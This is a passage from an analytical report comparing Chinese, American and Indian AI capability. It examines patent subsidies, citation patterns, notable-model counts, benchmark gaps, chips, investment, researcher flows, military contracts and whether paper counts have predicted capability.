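The surge in Indian applications has hardly affected the international comparison of AI patents. According to Stanford HAI, India accounted for about 530 of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, or 0.4%. Counting grants therefore removes most of the inflation in India's filings, but it can't do this for a country whose patent office grants many subsidised patents.

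### Subsidies and targets in China

Shanghai began to subsidise patents in 1999, and other local governments soon copied it. A subsidy that exceeds the fees makes even a useless patent profitable, and officials with patent targets have a reason to keep paying for such patents. Guan (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, says China's incentives help inventors through the early stage, when private money is scarce, but warns that relying on patent counts and tying many rewards together can encourage superficial filings.

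Chinese patents filed near the end of the year received fewer citations from later patents, according to a 2021 *Nature Biotechnology* article on the effect of government targets, as summarised by China IPR, a blog on Chinese intellectual property. This suggests that targets encourage weaker filings, because annual targets fall due in December and there is no obvious reason for good ideas to be rarer then. However, companies rushing to spend their yearly budgets could produce a similar pattern, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of targets.

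In January 2021 the national patent office, CNIPA, ordered local governments to stop subsidizing patent applications by June and granted patents by 2025, as China IP Law Update (2021) reported. A year later it told them to cut the remaining subsidies by at least 25 percentage points a year, according to Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022). CNIPA officials said they wanted to eliminate applications that do not protect real innovation.

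In the first half of 2025, CNIPA granted 394,462 invention patents, which receive a full examination. This was 28.75% fewer than a year earlier. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025) suggests the end of subsidies as one possible cause, though CNIPA gave no reason. Grants of utility models, a lesser type of patent, fell by 21.71%. China had begun to check utility models for inventiveness, and National Law Review (2025) says a weaker economy may also have contributed.

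The newest AI figures end in 2024, just before this drop. If China's AI grants fell by the same 28.75% and other countries' grants stayed level, China's share would fall from 74% to about 67%. China would still have more than four times as many grants as the United States.

### How large is China's lead?

China had 97,990 of the AI patents granted in 2024 (74.2%) and the United States had 15,920 (12.1%), according to Stanford HAI. (Stanford HAI's text gives 15,290 for the United States, but the 15,920 in its chart matches the percentage.) In 2015, the United States had 42.8% and China had less than 20%.

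A different definition of AI gives much larger numbers and a smaller Chinese lead. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States. Its Chinese total is larger than the roughly 121,000 that Stanford HAI counts for the whole world that year. China has 3.8 times as many patents as the United States in the paper's 2023 data and 6.2 times as many in Stanford HAI's 2024 data.

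The choice matters even more over a longer period. Fang and colleagues count almost equal numbers of AI patents granted in the two countries from 2010 to 2023, about 660,000 in the United States and 652,000 in China. *Owning the Intelligence*, which uses Stanford HAI's data for the same years, reports 220,463 for Chinese applicants and 80,371 for American applicants. Part of the difference arises because foreign companies hold many US patents, and Fang and colleagues count these as American.

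Fang and colleagues trained a language model on patents that people had labelled as AI or not AI. In a test, 97.0% of the patents it labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91.3% of all the AI patents. They report corresponding figures of 40.5% and 37.5% for the US patent office's program. But the people who built the test set chose its examples to train such programs, and ordinary patents are often harder to classify. The model also uses a very broad definition of AI, labelling about a fifth of all patents granted in either country in 2023 as AI.

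### Are Chinese AI patents worth anything?

Share prices offer one check on whether companies obtain patents only to collect subsidies, since investors should have little reason to care about such patents. Fang and colleagues estimated each patent's value from the unusual part of the change in a listed company's share price around the grant date. In both China and the United States, AI patents were worth more on average than other patents, in every subfield they examined. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one.

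This is good evidence that not all Chinese AI patents are empty, at least for listed companies, but it does not measure how many are. A few valuable patents can raise the average, and investors may have paid extra for anything labelled AI. Also, the comparison group is other Chinese patents, which subsidies may have inflated just as much.

Listed companies hold only some of China's AI patents. Universities and state-owned companies also hold many, and six of the 20 largest holders in *Owning the Intelligence* are Chinese universities. Fang and colleagues defend these patents by pointing out that 53% of the citations in private Chinese companies' patents go to universities and state-owned companies, and 47% to other private companies. This argument is convincing only if universities and state-owned companies hold well under half of the patents available to cite. Otherwise, the 53% could simply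 reflect how many patents they hold.

### The AI pilot zones

Since 2019 the Chinese government has named some cities as AI pilot zones, and several studies use them to test whether AI policy improves innovation. A rise in the number of patents alone would be weak evidence that the zones increased capability.

Hao and Rui (2026), in *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation*, used difference-in-differences to compare listed companies in cities that became pilot zones with companies elsewhere from 2011 to 2023. They measured the excess of low-value environmental patents over real inventive progress, so a company that merely filed more weak patents would do worse. They found that this excess fell in the pilot zones, most clearly among private companies, manufacturers and companies facing strong competition. The result suggests that industrial policy doesn't have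 to lower patent quality. But the study concerns green technology, and a company can produce better water treatment patents without becoming better at AI.

Shen and Jin (2026) studied a separate pilot programme and report that it raised companies' level of innovation, research spending and research efficiency. Research spending is a useful additional measure because a company can't raise it by filing more patents. But it is an input to innovation, and companies may relabel ordinary costs as research when the government favours research.

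Neither study's main results concern how well a company's AI systems work or how much they earn. The government also chose the cities, and if it chose places where companies were already improving faster, a difference-in-differences estimate of the zones' effect would include progress that would have happened anyway.

### Forward citations

A patent receives a forward citation when a later patent refers to it. According to Stanford HAI, US patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. It also estimates that 19% of US patents remain uncited ten years after publication, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

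Chinese patents are newer on average, which lowers their total citations. This age difference explains less of the gap in uncited patents, because the method compares patents at the same age. But a high uncited share doesn't prove that subsidies produced worthless patents. South Korea's share is 42%, almost the same as China's, and South Korea has more AI patents per person than any other country.

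Patent citations have a home bias too. *Owning the Intelligence* shows where citations to patents granted up to 2023 came from, so readers can look only at those from Japan, the European Union and South Korea.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 80,371 | 220,463 |
| Forward citations | 1,147,971 | 651,202 |
| Share of citations from the same country | 66% | 91% |
| Forward citations per patent | 14.3 | 3.0 |
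| Citations from Japan, the EU and South Korea | 144,751 | 17,221 |
| The same, per 100 patents | 180 | 8 |

Home bias therefore makes China look better than it otherwise would. These outsiders give US patents more than eight times as many citations as Chinese patents, although the United States has little more than a third as many patents.

The true difference in usefulness is probably smaller. US law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier patents they know of, which lengthens the reference lists in US patents. Japanese and Korean companies must do the same when they file in the US, and they may find English documents more easily than Chinese ones. *Owning the Intelligence* cites research that found that citations, renewals and share-price reactions often give conflicting results about which patents are good.

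Stanford HAI appears to have the citation pattern backwards when it writes that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite US patents much less. In *Owning the Intelligence*, Chinese patents cite American AI patents 137,950 times, and American patents cite Chinese ones 26,331 times. Fang and colleagues likewise find that Chinese AI inventors draw on US patents more than other Chinese inventors do, while American AI inventors draw on Chinese patents less than other American inventors do.

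### Filings abroad

Another way to find valuable patents is to count only inventions that their owners protect in other countries. A foreign application requires extra fees, local lawyers and often a translation, so few owners would pay for one just to meet a domestic patent target.

India does better on this check than on the domestic count. NCSES credits it with 954 international AI patents in 2024, compared with about 530 AI grants in Stanford HAI's data. The definitions differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that NCSES assigns patents to the country where the inventors live. Indian engineers who work for foreign companies may produce many inventions that those companies patent elsewhere.

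The check is less reliable for China, because Chinese subsidies also covered foreign patents. Managing IP's *Data* reports that Chinese applicants filed less at major patent offices after the government cancelled subsidies, and that local lawyers expected the decline to continue for years. The subsidies had apparently paid for some of the filings that analysts would have taken as a sign of quality.

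### Inventions that companies keep secret

A patent applicant has to explain the invention publicly. This reveals little about a product like a pen, which anyone can take apart. But a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can often keep its training methods secret, and might find it hard to prove that a rival had copied them. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

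Most of the largest AI patent holders are not leading model developers. IBM holds the most AI patents from 2010 to 2023, with 9,138, but is not among the 20 organisations with the highest number of notable models in 2025. OpenAI leads that list with 19 models and is not among the 20 largest patent holders. Only Google, Baidu and Tsinghua University are on both lists. Some of the model developers are too young to have had many patents granted by 2023, but Meta and Alibaba are old enough and are still not among the 20 largest holders.

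## What national AI capability consists of, and how much of it is published

Papers contain many of the ideas behind AI models. But a country also needs chips to train and run the models, people who know how to do it, money to pay for both, and businesses and armed forces that use the results. Most of this produces few papers, so premise 4, that countries build capability from work their researchers openly publish, is only partly true.

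| Part of capability | More direct measures | What appears in papers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced models | Test scores, months behind the leader | Some methods, with many details missing |
| Computing power | Chips installed, electricity supplied to data centres | Chips used for a particular experiment, at most |
| Skilled people | Head counts, migration | The names of those who publish |
| Money | Investment, government spending | The names of some funders |
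| Spread of use | Surveys of workers and companies, productivity | Very little |
| Military use | Contracts, exercises, equipment in service | Early research, seldom purchases |

The three countries rank very differently on these measures than on papers. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's AI Index and from a news summary of it, ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026).

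| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | probably none |
| Data centres | 5,427 | fewer than 543 | fewer than 543 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | not given |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | not counted | 50,460 |
| Employees who regularly use AI at work | about half | over 80% | over 80% |

India publishes slightly more AI papers than the United States, but it probably had no notable models, compared with 59 for the United States. India does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models, which includes several places with only one.

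### Why there are two counts of notable models

The first version of Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) gives the United States 50 notable models in 2025 and China 30. The revised version gives them 59 and 35. Both versions use Epoch AI's database, which Stanford HAI copied on 12 February for the first and on 22 April for the second. Epoch AI added more models from 2025 between those dates. The ratio between the two countries hardly changed, because the American count rose by 18% and the Chinese count by 17%.

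The date of the copy affects trends more. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year, but the first version of the chapter reports that releases fell in every major region. Epoch AI also adds older models to its data, so a 2024 figure from the previous year's edition is probably too low for a fair comparison. The revised chapter still describes a fall, although its worldwide total rises from 98 models in 2024 to 102 in 2025.

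The count of notable models depends partly on publishing. A high citation rate is one of Epoch AI's criteria for notability, and Stanford HAI assigns a model to a country based on the author affiliations in the paper introducing it. The count also gives a small specialised model the same weight as the best general one.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. China published more than twice as many AI papers as the United States in those years.

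The 2.7% gap that Lynch reported for March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. Arena uses a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 39 points means that people should prefer the American model with a probability of

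1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) = 56%

The 2.7% figure has no such meaning, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would leave every prediction unchanged but raise the gap to 8.4%.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could reduce the gap to weeks.

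Kimi K3 did worse at hacking, which matters more to armed forces. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing ways to exploit software flaws. A country's models can therefore be nearly level with the best in user votes but well behind in hacking.

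Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported on 4 December that the model had taken 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model. On a separate index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, it scored 46 to 47, which was 11 to 12 points, or about a fifth, below the leading closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* had given it 55 and ranked it fourth of 215 models. A change in the index's tests may explain the difference.

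A percentage gap means little unless its scale is given. On 9 October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Lynch's measure had already shown 2.7% in March, so the two figures can't come from the same measure.

As of December 2026, the best public Chinese model is probably three to eight months behind the best American one. The gap may be growing again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it could reach nine months because of export controls on chips, the immaturity of Chinese alternatives, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a rival's output. Publishing more papers would not remove any of these obstacles, except perhaps by helping Chinese engineers design better chips.

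### Chips and money

According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI chips had the combined computing capacity of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025, and the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the leading chips. A country with the money and US permission to buy them can quickly add capacity without publishing anything.

The number of data centres is a crude measure of computing capacity, much as the number of papers is a crude measure of research. One data centre may contain a few hundred AI chips and another 100,000. Stanford HAI finds that American companies use more computation to train their models than Chinese companies do, but warns that the leading American companies no longer report how much they use.

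Good methods can make up for a large shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 with about 4.0 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. The American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3, nearly 90 times as many. Yet R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index and Grok 3 scores 138.7, a difference well within the margins of error. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency to the extent that the company also spent computation on failed experiments. Even so, such a large gap in computation suggests that research matters a great deal, and this is the best argument for premise 4.

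Private investment figures exaggerate the American advantage over China, but not by enough to change who leads. US private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. These figures leave out Chinese government funds. According to ciw.news, those funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies from 2000 to 2023. Even if China had spent all of this in the last ten of those years, it would add only about $18 billion a year, and the American total would still be nine times China's. Neither country's figure includes what established companies such as Google and Alibaba spend out of their profits.

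Investment alone is also a poor measure of capability, because a nine-fold lead in investment has produced a lead of only a few months in models. A dollar buys more work where engineers earn less, and a company that copies a known method avoids the cost of finding it.

India depends heavily on foreign capital. Microsoft has promised $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there, and Amazon plans to invest over $35 billion in the country by 2030. American companies will decide much of what runs in the data centres, even though these will be in India.

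### Companies publish less about their best work

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and many others built on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons.

Google became more secretive too. The head of its AI research told staff to publish papers only after the company had turned their work into products, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (Tiku and De Vynck, *Washington Post*, 2023). By 2025, Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, according to *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Heikkilä and Morris, *Financial Times*, 2025).

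The decline is visible among the most cited papers. Stanford HAI credits companies with 17 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2021, 19 in 2022 and only six in 2024, although their share of notable models grew over the same years. The count of six must exclude papers that companies wrote with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024 and Microsoft to five. Some of the fall may therefore reflect more joint work rather than less publishing.

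If companies stopped publishing their AI research, the national ranking by paper count would change little, even though the lost papers would include those that explain how the best models work. Companies account for 24.6% of American AI papers and 18% of Chinese ones. Without these papers, China's lead over the United States would grow only from 2.4 times as many papers to about 2.65 times, if one ignores joint papers.

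### DeepSeek and the value of academic research

DeepSeek, which a Chinese hedge fund manager founded in 2023, has been much more open. Its report on the V3 model describes the design and states that training took about 2.8 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. In September 2025 *Nature* published its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which learned to reason through a method the company had described in an earlier paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Some of the earlier paper's authors were also at Tsinghua University and Peking University. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers that beat the group's average more likely.

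DeepSeek's papers support premise 4 because they contain methods that produced a strong model. But databases credit the papers to China, even though companies in any country with enough chips and skilled engineers, including the United States, can use the methods. This is a serious problem for any national count of papers, even one free of fraud and salami slicing.

Researchers' training is harder for other countries to copy. Zegart and Johnston (2025), of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, traced the careers of more than 200 authors of DeepSeek papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. More than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of them had returned to China.

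Z.ai is another case like DeepSeek. According to CAISI, researchers from Tsinghua founded the company, which in January 2026 became the first major Chinese AI developer to list its shares. Tsinghua itself has produced 26 notable models since 2014, as many as Stanford.

Academic research may therefore build capability even when nobody needs the resulting papers. A doctoral student who runs a pointless experiment still learns to train a model, and may later do it well for a company. This is the best defence of China's large paper count. It applies much less to a student who buys authorship of a paper or just changes the dataset in someone else's code, but the count includes all these students' papers equally.

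### India's researchers

India has many AI researchers, though fewer highly trained ones than the total suggests. ThePrint reports that India ranks second in the world for AI authors and inventors, ahead of Germany, but the data come from the company Zeki, which does not cover China. Zeki finds people through their papers, datasets and models, so pressure to publish may inflate India's total, and the total may omit engineers at secretive companies.

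Of the Indians in the data, 18.5% have a doctorate, compared with 42% of the Americans. That makes about 9,300 people in India and 92,600 in the United States. The American pool is 4.4 times as large as India's but has ten times as many people with doctorates. Germany's pool is slightly smaller than India's but has about 12,500 people with doctorates. A doctorate is a common route into the research teams that train new models, though it is not essential for building AI systems.

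ThePrint describes a brain drain because India had the largest net outflow of any country in the data in 2025, at −16.9. This figure is apparently the average number of people per month, not a percentage, since every value in Stanford HAI's chart is a whole number divided by 12. India's net loss would then be about 203 people a year, or 0.4% of its pool.

India had a large net loss of researchers for years, but the loss shrank near the end of the period charted on Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) web page. Meanwhile, the United States' net gain fell from a peak of about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025. India is losing fewer researchers at least partly because fewer are moving to the United States.

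Current emigration is too small to explain why India has no notable models, unless the 200 who leave are the best researchers. Past emigration is a more plausible cause. When a researcher published as a student in India and then joined an American laboratory, the papers counted towards India's total, but the United States gained the capability. India also lacks large companies that train their own frontier models, so many of the researchers who stay work on other things.

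### Does invention matter less than use?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. His *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, that can improve almost every industry. They raise productivity only after companies across the economy have learned to use them, which usually takes decades. The country whose companies adopt them most widely gains the most, whether or not it made the main discoveries.

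In Ding's account, this depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant scientists. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in much of chemistry, but the United States became the strongest industrial economy by spreading machine production across many industries and training mechanical engineers to run it. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States because of its success in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies put computers to use more widely.

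Ding applied the idea to China in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023). He found that China did much better on measures of innovation than on measures of how widely new technologies spread through its economy. If he is right, even a perfect count of papers would overstate China's strength, because it would not measure that spread.

Newer surveys give some reason to doubt that China still has this weakness in AI. Over 80% of Chinese employees say they regularly use AI at work, compared with about half of Americans. In 2024 China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI devices and agents to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027.

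These figures are inconclusive. An employee who asks a chatbot to correct an email counts as much as one who has redesigned a production line with AI, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach educated people in cities. Many industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. Ding's argument is about productivity, which none of these figures measure.

Another objection is that AI may not behave like electricity. If AI systems can speed up AI research, a country with a small lead could widen it before its rivals have had decades to adopt the technology. A single advanced model could also be decisive in cyber operations without being widely used. Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions, which are too few to rule out either possibility. The winners also had other advantages, such as the large American market.

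Still, the release of models whose weights anyone can download supports Ding's argument. A company in Mumbai can run Kimi K3 without knowing how to train it, if it has the chips. By this standard, India is stronger than its lack of notable models suggests. AI skills appear on Indian LinkedIn profiles at three times the global average rate, although people choose which skills to list and LinkedIn members are not typical of Indian workers.

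### What military contracts show

A paper on finding ships in satellite images may have a civilian purpose, a military one or both. It rarely shows whether a navy bought the system it describes. Purchase records can show the buyer, the supplier, the purpose and sometimes the price.

For *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), researchers at Georgetown's CSET searched more than 66,000 purchase records that units of China's armed forces and state defence companies had made public in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. They estimated that the armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI. Much of the equipment was for autonomous vehicles and intelligence analysis, but the military also bought systems to predict when machines would need repairs, an application that is useful to an army but unlikely to attract many citations.

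A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, which listed 1,560 suppliers. Of the 338 suppliers that won more than one contract, nearly three quarters were companies and other organisations without declared state ownership, and most of these were young. Analysts who looked only at papers from military universities would miss many of these organisations.

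The US Defense Department accounted for 73% of federal spending on AI contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024, according to ThePrint. It signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. These agreements let it use models whose makers publish few details of how the models work. India's known spending is far smaller. The country has set aside about 1 billion rupees ($12 million) a year for its defence AI agency, though its armed forces may also buy AI through their ordinary budgets. Its defence ministry presented 75 AI products in 2022.

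Contract records are also an incomplete measure of capability. Governments keep the most sensitive contracts secret, and China can withdraw records once foreign analysts start to use them. A published contract shows that a military wanted a system and paid for it, but not that soldiers can use it in a war.

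## Whether counts have predicted capability

Old forecasts provide a test of premise 5, that counts change before capability does. Several well-known forecasts from 2019 to 2023 drew on papers or patents. Forecasts of growth in the number of highly cited Chinese papers did well. Forecasts that China would lead in AI itself have not come true so far, although most give a date that is still years away or no date at all.

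### The Allen Institute's forecast of papers

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, published in March 2019, Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI predicted when China would overtake the United States in highly cited AI papers. They ranked each year's papers by citations and extended the trends of the previous five years in a straight line. In 2018 the United States had 29% of the most cited tenth of papers and China had 26.5%. Cady and Etzioni expected China to take the lead in the most cited half in 2019, the most cited tenth in 2020 and the most cited 1% by 2025.

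Later data mostly support the forecasts. CSET found China and the United States level in the top 5% in 2019, slightly sooner than forecast. Stanford HAI found that China passed the United States in citations to AI journal articles in 2020, but not in citations to conference papers.

The prediction for 2025 is harder to score, because the later figures cover wider or narrower groups than the top 1%. In Hung's data for 2025, China's share of the most cited quarter of papers is about 3.6 times the American share. Among the 100 most cited papers of 2024 (0.04% of that year's total), the United States still led China by 46 to 41 in Stanford HAI's count. The top 1% lies between these two groups, so by 2025 China had probably taken the lead there or come close.

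Cady and Etzioni used data on past papers to predict future ones, but news reports presented the result as a prediction about AI capability. The Star's *Researchers* (2019), a news agency report from the same week, opened with the claim that China was "poised to overtake the United States in artificial intelligence". GeekWire compared the result with China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that Chinese researchers were on track to lead well before then. The study did not measure any AI systems, and it described the United States as firmly ahead in best-paper awards.

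### Forecasts of Chinese leadership

In 2020 Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, explicitly treated research papers as evidence of national power in their Belfer Center essay *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They cited the Allen Institute's forecast as a sign that China was preparing a "generational advantage" in AI, and added that China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018. Papers and patents were one of six kinds of evidence, alongside products, share values, competitions, talent and the political environment. They concluded that China was on course to overtake the United States within a decade.

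That decade has about four years left. The best public Chinese models are still a few months behind, so the forecast has not come true, but it could. Allison and Schmidt also predicted, more narrowly, that the United States would keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for the next decade. That prediction has held up well. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.

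The essay is hard to prove wrong because it allows for both outcomes. It says China has the advantage if the 2020s are about applying known methods, and the United States does if breakthroughs matter more. It also acknowledges some limits of the counts it cites, noting that patents differ in value and that China was behind in breakthrough papers.

Schmidt also chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which approved its final report in March 2021. According to the commission's *Final Report Executive Summary*, China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. Axios covered the report under a much stronger headline, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commission's statement doesn't mention papers, so whether it proves right would be little evidence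 of whether paper counts predict capability. Trends have also arguably changed since then, because the United States has restricted chip exports to China and American private investment in AI has soared.

These two forecasts should not count as independent evidence, because Schmidt helped produce both. He also sometimes gave a longer horizon. Vanian (2020), in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"*, quotes him warning that Americans might regret their inaction "in 10 or 20 years".

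*Who Is Winning the AI Race* (January 2021), from the Washington think tank ITIF, used several measures and has proved more accurate. It concluded that the United States still had a substantial lead, that China was closing the gap in some areas and that the European Union was falling behind. Counts of notable models for 2025 give the same order, with only two from all of Europe in the first version of Stanford HAI's chapter. Papers alone would have given a different order, since Hung's data for 2025 put China first and the European Union ahead of the United States by 12.4% to 12.0%.

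### ASPI's technology tracker

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, has made the most systematic attempt to predict future capability from papers. Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues searched Web of Science for papers from 2018 to 2022 in 44 technologies for its first tracker, *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2023). They kept the most cited 10% in each technology and split the credit for joint papers. China led in 37 and the United States in the other seven.

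| Technology | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 36.6% | 13.3% |
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% |
| Natural language processing | 23.6% | 25.7% |
| Advanced chip design and fabrication | 21.2% | 24.2% |

Gaida and colleagues expect highly cited papers to come before new technology. They point to research which found that patents cite 80% of the most cited 0.01% of papers and 40% of the top 1%, but almost none of the bottom half. A count of highly cited papers is therefore a better indicator than a count of all papers, though companies in any country can use the research.

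The tracker's record is mixed even for technologies where China's lead is largest. China published 48.5% of the highly cited research on advanced aircraft engines, more than four times the American share. But a researcher quoted in *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies*, a *Nature* news story copied on e-mc2.gr, says that Chinese engines still can't match the best American and European ones for performance, reliability or durability. Gaida and colleagues had themselves warned that making a reliable engine takes different skills from researching one.

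AI chips are a similar case. American companies supply most of the world's AI chips, but China leads in highly cited research on AI hardware. ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* labels China's lead a "high monopoly risk", which means that China has at least three times as much of this research as the next country and at least eight of the ten leading institutions.

*ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker*, an article on the 2026 update in the institute's magazine, The Strategist, says the data indicate a country's future technological level, not its current one. In that update, China led research in 69 of 74 technologies, including natural language processing. But ASPI doesn't say how many years a research lead should take to become a technological one, so no observation could show that the forecast has failed.

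ASPI has claimed some successes in hindsight. Gaida and colleagues argue that a tracker would have made China's 2021 test of a hypersonic missile less surprising, given China's strength in related research. However, their data run to 2022, so they include papers published after the test. A fair check would use only papers from before the test and would also count the technologies in which a research lead did not lead to capability. ASPI keeps its search terms secret to stop countries from manipulating later editions. This is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it prevents outsiders from running such a check.

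### Did papers give early warning of DeepSeek?

DeepSeek is the strongest case for counts as predictors of capability. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and the Nasdaq share index then fell 3.1%, according to the Lowy Institute. Within days, The Strategist's *Could've seen it coming* argued that ASPI's tracker had made such an advance foreseeable. China had passed the United States in highly cited machine learning papers in 2017, and from 2019 to 2023 it published 36.5% of them, while the United States published 15.4%. Tsinghua University, where several of DeepSeek's key researchers had studied, ranked second in the world in the field.

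Sceptics of the counts overlooked evidence of China's progress in AI. In 2021, CSET notes, several Chinese researchers wrote that their country's AI papers and patents were growing fast but that truly original ideas and breakthroughs were lacking. Anyone who concluded that most of the papers had little value would not have expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones four years later. China's rising share of papers at selective conferences was a particularly good reason to expect this.

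Choosing the right indicator is much easier afterwards, though. A language model such as R1 also belongs to natural language processing, where ASPI's figures for the same years put the United States narrowly ahead, by 24.8% to 24.1%. Chinese models were in fact months behind, which matches neither this near tie nor the large Chinese lead in the other field.

The counts also give no consistent idea of how long the wait should be.

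| Measure | Year China drew level or took the lead | Years until 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, Hung | 2005–2006 | 19–20 |
| Top 10% of machine learning papers, The Strategist | 2017 | 8 |
| All AI papers, Fudan University white paper | 2018 | 7 |
| Top 5% of AI papers, CSET | 2019 | 6 |
| Citations to AI journal articles, Stanford HAI | 2020 | 5 |
| 100 most cited AI papers, Stanford HAI | not by 2024 | none |

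A forecaster who saw China take the lead in 2006 would have waited almost two decades for R1. They would also have seen China's share fall from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, and might have abandoned the forecast just before the country's AI companies began to grow quickly. Much of that fall probably came from Chinese journals disappearing from the database. Cady and Etzioni also date China's lead to 2006, but this is not independent confirmation, because they used Microsoft Academic Graph, the predecessor of Hung's source, OpenAlex. In their data the surge in Chinese papers peaked in 2010, a year after China's share first peaked in Hung's.

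India is the main counterexample. Its share of AI papers in Hung's data rose from 1.1% in 2000 to 9.8% in 2025, almost ninefold, while China's rose about sevenfold. Yet India probably had no notable models in 2025. South Korea, with only 3.0% of the papers, had five.

ASPI counts only highly cited papers, and its 2026 update still ranks India second, ahead of the United States, in 16 technologies. This weakens one defence of the counts, which is that a better count would not have predicted Indian models because few Indian papers are among the most cited. A defender could also say that India needs more time, but a forecast that allows for a delay as long as China's is of little use to a government. On Hung's data, China's delay was 19 years. India already had 8.2% of AI papers in 2015, so with the same delay, a first competitive Indian model in 2034 would still fit the pattern.

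### What Hung's Granger tests examine

Hung applied a formal test of prediction to the paper counts, which readers could easily mistake for a test of premise 5. A Granger test asks whether the past values of one series help to predict another, beyond what the second series' own past already predicts. In its simplest form, with one year of history, the test for the United States and China uses the equation

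C(t) = a + b × C(t − 1) + c × U(t − 1) + error

C is China's share of AI papers, U is the American share and t is the year. If the coefficient c is clearly different from zero, last year's American share helps to predict this year's Chinese share. This doesn't mean that one causes the other.

Hung ran the test in both directions for every pair among China, the United States, the European Union and India, 12 tests in all. Two were significant at the usual 5% level. The American share helped to predict China's (p = 0.017), and the European share helped to predict the American one (p = 0.039). China's share fell just short of significance as a predictor of the American one (p = 0.061), and no test involving India was significant.

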